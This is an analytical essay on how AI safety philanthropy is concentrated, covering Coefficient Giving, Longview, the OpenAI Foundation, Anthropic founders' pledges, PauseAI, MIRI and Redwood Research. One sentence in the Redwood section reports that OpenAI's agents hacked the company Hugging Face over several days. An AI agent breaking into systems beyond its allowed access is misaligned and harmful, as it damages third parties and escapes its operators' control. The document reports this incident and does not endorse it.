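Influential people can also spread their priorities without a summit. Hendrycks blamed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models produce their answers, on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. If he was right, a balanced guest list would have done little to prevent it.

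Some people discuss AI strategy at meetings that CEA doesn't run. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes three days of discussions and simulated crises among policymakers, technologists, business leaders, national security experts, labor advocates and members of faith communities. The workshops drew on a wider range of society than the argument about the Summit, where labor and religious groups do not appear among the camps. But they were about the future of AI in general, not only its existential risks.

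The Center for Existential Safety's *Existential Safety Strategy Coordination Call* is closer to the Summit in subject. It is a monthly video meeting where leaders of organizations working on existential safety coordinate their strategies, and one session drew 26 people. Leaders register with their organization's email address, or send in its team page if they use a personal one. The head of a small group can therefore take part without a recommendation from anyone CEA knows, though they are probably less likely to get to know a major funder on a video call than over several days at a retreat.

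## Who funds and pursues AI safety strategies now

People CEA doesn't invite to its meetings can still pursue their own plans if they find funding. By 2026, AI safety had more donors and far more funding than before FTX collapsed. But Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still supplied over half of the money, and the largest new donors got their wealth from AI companies.

### How much comes from Coefficient

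*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum, estimates what 11 grantmakers gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. Its figures imply these shares:

| Grantmaker | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1,000 million | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
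| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| Six smaller grantmakers | $29 million | 5% | $50 million | 3% |
| Total | $554 million | | $1,780 million | |

The denominator is AI safety grants from these 11 bodies. It leaves out governments, research that AI companies pay for themselves, and individuals who give directly. Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient also funds other grantmakers on the list. The estimate for Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors, is double what it moved in the first half of 2026.

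Coefficient's own numbers are close to these. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2025 funding for technical safety, security and field-building at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient expects the figure to exceed $1 billion in 2026. If the 2025 figure is $351 million rather than $400 million, Coefficient's share for that year would be about 70 percent.

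Coefficient's 2026 share is less certain, mainly because of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba described more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalizing. The grants cover engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. If only a quarter of the foundation's expected $250 million goes to model safety, Coefficient's share rises from 56 to 63 percent.

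Economists often measure concentration by asking how many funders of equal size would be equally concentrated. The answer is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's amount. For 2025 that is

554² / (400² + 60² + 35² + 30² + …) ≈ 1.8

and for 2026 it is about 2.6. The field has gone from having slightly fewer than two equal funders, in effect, to having between two and three. Groups that Coefficient turns down may care more about the absolute amounts. Money from everyone else on the list was set to grow from $154 million to $780 million, enough to support many organizations that one funder dislikes.

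Counting a broader set of funders would lower Coefficient's share a little further. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that will spend $500 million over five years. If it spends $100 million a year, including it would lower Coefficient's share for 2026 to 53 percent. Humanity AI aims to reduce AI developers' control over the technology, a goal that overlaps with AI safety but did not originate in concern about extinction.

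### Research gets more than protest

Technical research is the easiest spending to count. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in technical safety grants in 2025, more than three times the $46 million in 2024. The 2025 grants make up about 39 percent of the bulletin's figure for Coefficient. The rest went to work such as computer security, training programs and policy. Coefficient's totals don't separate policy from advocacy.

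The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommended grants. By a rough count, $4.9 million of that, or 14 percent, was for five groups that mainly campaign for laws or public support: the AI Policy Institute, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Other grantees also work on policy, but as researchers or advisers.

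Large funders have legal reasons to prefer research to advocacy. American private foundations may not pay for election campaigns, and the tax code penalizes grants they earmark for lobbying. This helps explain why guests at CEA's 2026 Summit so often chose advocacy as a field that needed more money. Anthropic's new charitable fund, the next large source of money, may not meet that need, because the company has ruled out using it for lobbying and political giving.

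### Wealth from inside the AI companies

Anthropic's stock-market listing was only a rumor in December 2025, when jenn wrote "The funding conversation we left unfinished". The company listed in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. At that price, its seven founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also planned to put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Many of its 5,300 employees could also become donors, though many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

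jenn did not argue about who should control the money. The post recalled 2022, when members warned that FTX's generosity was attracting people who had learned to say the right things to get grants. The collapse ended that discussion before anyone had worked out what sudden wealth does to a community that runs on trust, and jenn expected the same problems to return.

In a reply that bears more directly on pluralism, a commenter feared that donors with jobs or large investments in AI companies would bias the movement against campaigns to pause AI, even if they never asked for anything. Members might stop defending a pause in public for fear of annoying future donors, and advisers might stop recommending pause groups to their other clients. For example, if an adviser persuaded one client to fund a protest group, a second client who works at Anthropic might complain that her own gifts had freed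 the first client's money for the protests. The adviser could avoid this problem by never suggesting the group to anyone.

The commenter wanted organizations to publish how much they receive from such donors and to limit the share of their budgets that comes from this money. The most sensitive groups, such as those advising on AI policy, might refuse large gifts from these donors. These rules are sensible for an organization with other donors, but much harder to follow for a new one whose only offer comes from an Anthropic employee.

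Another commenter thought the discussion was premature, because expecting the money looked like wishful thinking and rich people usually run their own foundations, as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz had, instead of handing a fortune to a community. The first objection no longer holds after the listing. The second may still prove right, in which case the new money would bypass the movement's existing grantmakers but stay under the control of a few founders.

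If Anthropic's founders gave 1 percent of the pledged $112 billion to AI safety each year, they would add $1.12 billion to the 2026 total. Coefficient's share would fall to about a third, and the founders would provide about 39 percent. The field would then have two dominant sources instead of one, and the larger would be seven colleagues who share an interest in defending the same company. Several thousand employees choosing charities separately would spread power much more widely, especially if they used different advisers.

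The founders' donations would also not remove their conflict of interest. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the pledges are voluntary and revocable. Under the planned rules, the founders would together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how to cast those votes, and so have a say in whether Anthropic slows down.

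The older donors also have ties to this wealth. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* points out that Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried were all early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have since moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they don't profit from it personally. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warned that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A crash in AI shares would shrink the OpenAI Foundation's assets and the Anthropic donors' fortunes at the same time. Having more donors does little to protect grantees if all the donors hold the same kind of asset.

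### Protesters, pessimists and civil servants

Four groups with different strategies show how much freedom each kind of money buys.

| Group | Strategy | Known sources of money | Who sets its plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | Protest and lobby to halt advanced AI | Donations from the public | Its own leaders |
| MIRI | Persuade governments to stop the race to superintelligence | Tallinn and other private donors | Its own leaders |
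| Britain's AI Security Institute | Test advanced models and advise government | Taxpayers | Government and the institute's directors |
| Redwood Research | Develop ways to control AI that may be untrustworthy | Largely Coefficient | Its own leaders, with encouragement to expand from Coefficient |

The pause campaign needed the least approval from large funders. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in spring 2023, and Holly Elmore built the separate American group. Both could hold protests without that approval, but money limits the size of their groups. The published list of Survival and Flourishing Fund grants for 2025 includes no PauseAI group, even though Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. The groups may not have applied.

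Their position has also gained allies independent of effective altruism. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, as the magazine Reason reported that November. Large safety funders mostly avoided this strategy, but it now has sponsors in both chambers, and grantmakers cannot withdraw the bill. Congress has not passed it.

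MIRI depended more on how a particular funder makes its decisions. It is older than effective altruism and never needed the movement's approval to exist, but by early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had stopped funding it. Its support from Tallinn came through an unusual procedure that used twelve evaluators. Six formed a main panel, and two panels of three gave special attention to fairness and freedom, respectively. Each evaluator estimated how much good another dollar to each applicant would do at every level of funding. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator, software combined their estimates, and he could adjust the results.

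The main panel recommended $46,000 for MIRI, and the freedom panel recommended $1.56 million. A single panel would probably have left MIRI with very little, so the split is good evidence that one donor can fund a wider range of views by consulting people who disagree. But MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, both sat on the main panel, which lost two likely supporters if they abstained on their own employer. All but $215,000 of the money was a matching pledge, which MIRI could collect only by finding other donors.

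Government institutes depend least on the movement's money. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute that November and was later renamed. That is more than the roughly $87 million that Tallinn's fund distributed from 2019 through 2023. The institute's budget mostly pays for its own staff and testing, so it doesn't belong in a total of charitable grants. The government needed no funder's approval to create the institute, although it draws on some of the same people as the movement.

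Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years. One of Redwood's scientists, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. The movement's main funder is therefore paying for real scrutiny of an AI company. Redwood can choose its own research, but it could hardly keep growing at this rate if Coefficient stopped funding it.

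### Whether the reforms had anything to do with it

Most of the rival strategies appeared too early for the break-up of Effective Ventures (EV) to have caused them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Britain's taskforce and PauseAI followed that spring, and the British and American safety institutes followed in November. EV announced its break-up in December 2023, and the first large project for which it gave a date left in August 2024.

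Tallinn's giving follows a similar pattern. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that its regular rounds distributed about $18 million in 2022 and $42 million in 2023 (including $9.6 million organized by a separate program, Lightspeed Grants). In 2024 the total fell to about $24 million. Tallinn may have given more in 2023 to replace money that FTX had promised or to respond to faster AI progress, neither of which has much to do with EV's board.

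EV's break-up could still have helped later, since a project with its own board can take risks that a shared charity would have vetoed. Longview, the most likely example, left EV by October 2024, and the money it directed to AI safety more than doubled in 2025. But Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million that October, which would have paid for growth under any legal structure, and AI fortunes were rising throughout.

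Of the 11 grantmakers in the bulletin, only Longview, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund had been EV projects or parts of one. Longview and BlueDot account for $294 million of the $626 million by which outside money was due to rise in 2026. Leaving EV could therefore explain at most 47 percent of that rise, and none of Coefficient's own increase. The true effect is probably a small fraction of that limit. MIRI, PauseAI, the OpenAI Foundation and the government institutes were never part of EV, so its trustees had no power over them to give up.

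A second possible link is that the reformers' arguments influenced funders. Reformers spent 2023 arguing that relying on one donor was dangerous, and funders have since acted as if they agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began its matching pledges in 2025 partly to diversify the funding landscape. Coefficient changed its name partly to show that it wanted to work with many donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too much on one funder. But anyone who lost a grant when FTX collapsed learned this from the loss itself. The collapse prompted both the reforms and the search for new donors, so the two would have appeared together even if neither affected the other.

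Public attention after ChatGPT best explains the protests and the bills in Congress, because it gave politicians voters who cared about the issue. Governments' entry into the field explains the institutes almost by definition, but governments were reacting to ChatGPT and to warnings from AI researchers, some of whom the movement had supported for years.

Faster AI progress best explains the sudden growth in spending. In March 2026 Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, thought its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By August it had committed $352 million in a single month, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient said it was moving quickly mainly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years and because organizations should be ready for a wave of new donations. It did not mention the governance reforms, though one wouldn't expect an official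 account of a funding increase to do so.

The damage to effective altruism's reputation probably affected what AI groups call themselves more than how they are funded. It gave them a reason to drop the label, as most of the specialists CEA surveyed in 2023 had advised. The pressure has continued. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the Trump White House had sharply criticized the movement, emphasizing its less conventional interests, such as animal welfare and how the value of an infant's life compares with an adult's. Dropping the label makes a group easier for politicians to support, but its funder may stay the same.

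### What still passes through a few hands

The size of Coefficient's individual grants is the clearest sign of central influence. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. The grant is more than four times the total that Tallinn's fund recommended in 2025.

An AI safety group with several donors may still get most of its money from one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's main supporters. Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant records lists a three-year, $28.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy in September 2025. If the group counted that whole grant in its total, Open Philanthropy supplied up to about 95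 percent of the money. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000, most of it conditional on matching donations.

Coefficient's AI team also sees it as part of its job to help start organizations it thinks should exist, and Project Tailwind looks for founders, including staff of AI companies. This may be the quickest way to get useful work done, but someone who needs tens of millions of dollars to open a research institute has a strong reason to propose the one Coefficient already wants. Berger acknowledges this danger in his letter and warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

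Influence through shared advice is harder to see than influence through shared funding. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, about a fifth of its total, and its team for working with such donors grew from two people to ten. These donors keep control of their money, and some may reject many of Coefficient's suggestions. But if they accept most of them, their money adds to Coefficient's influence even as it reduces the share that comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

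Longview has its own advisers and clients, so it is a real alternative to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Yet Open Philanthropy's grants database lists ten grants to Longview worth about $22 million, including $16 million from October 2024. Longview, the second-largest source of recommendations in AI safety, has therefore relied on Coefficient, the largest, for part of its budget. That doesn't prove that Longview follows Coefficient's wishes, but a donor looking for a second opinion should know about it.

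Donors also have very few advisers to choose from. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on a tiny number of people to find and vet projects. Coefficient benefits from the claim because it was hiring, but its grantmakers also name staff time as their main limit.

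Efforts to keep new donors from being misled could give the same advisers more influence. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* argues that flattery and dishonesty make donors suspicious, whereas trust lets them defer to experts. This is good advice for avoiding grifters like those of 2022, but it also recreates the arrangement that reformers complained about after FTX, in which many people rely on a few trusted judges.

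Coefficient's early grants influence who works at organizations it doesn't fund. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS now trains several cohorts of about 100 people a year, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in the field. Berger, who disclosed that his wife works at MATS, wrote that alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so it helps decide who gets started in the field, though its alumni can form their own views.

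Senior staff move between the main institutions too. Jacob Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient before joining the OpenAI Foundation, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. He works on life sciences there, so his move is weak evidence about AI strategy. Claire Zabel, who was one of EV's five British trustees in 2022, is a closer link to the period before the collapse. She helped choose the Coordination Forum's guests in 2023 and now leads the Coefficient team that plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years.

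Some money from the movement's central donors reaches people who have criticized its central organizations. In 2026, Oliver Habryka, who disputed EV's account of its reforms, announced a new fund, Lightcone Commons. It uses Tallinn's method of combining several evaluators' judgments, with four rounds planned each year and $20 million in grants expected in the first year. Its initial donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund.

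Small donors are losing one of their options, Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which is closing after four years. More than 2,000 people gave through it, and it granted over $3.5 million. Longview still runs a private fund for AI work, which raised $20 million in its first nine months. Longview offers that fund's grant report to people considering giving more than $100,000.
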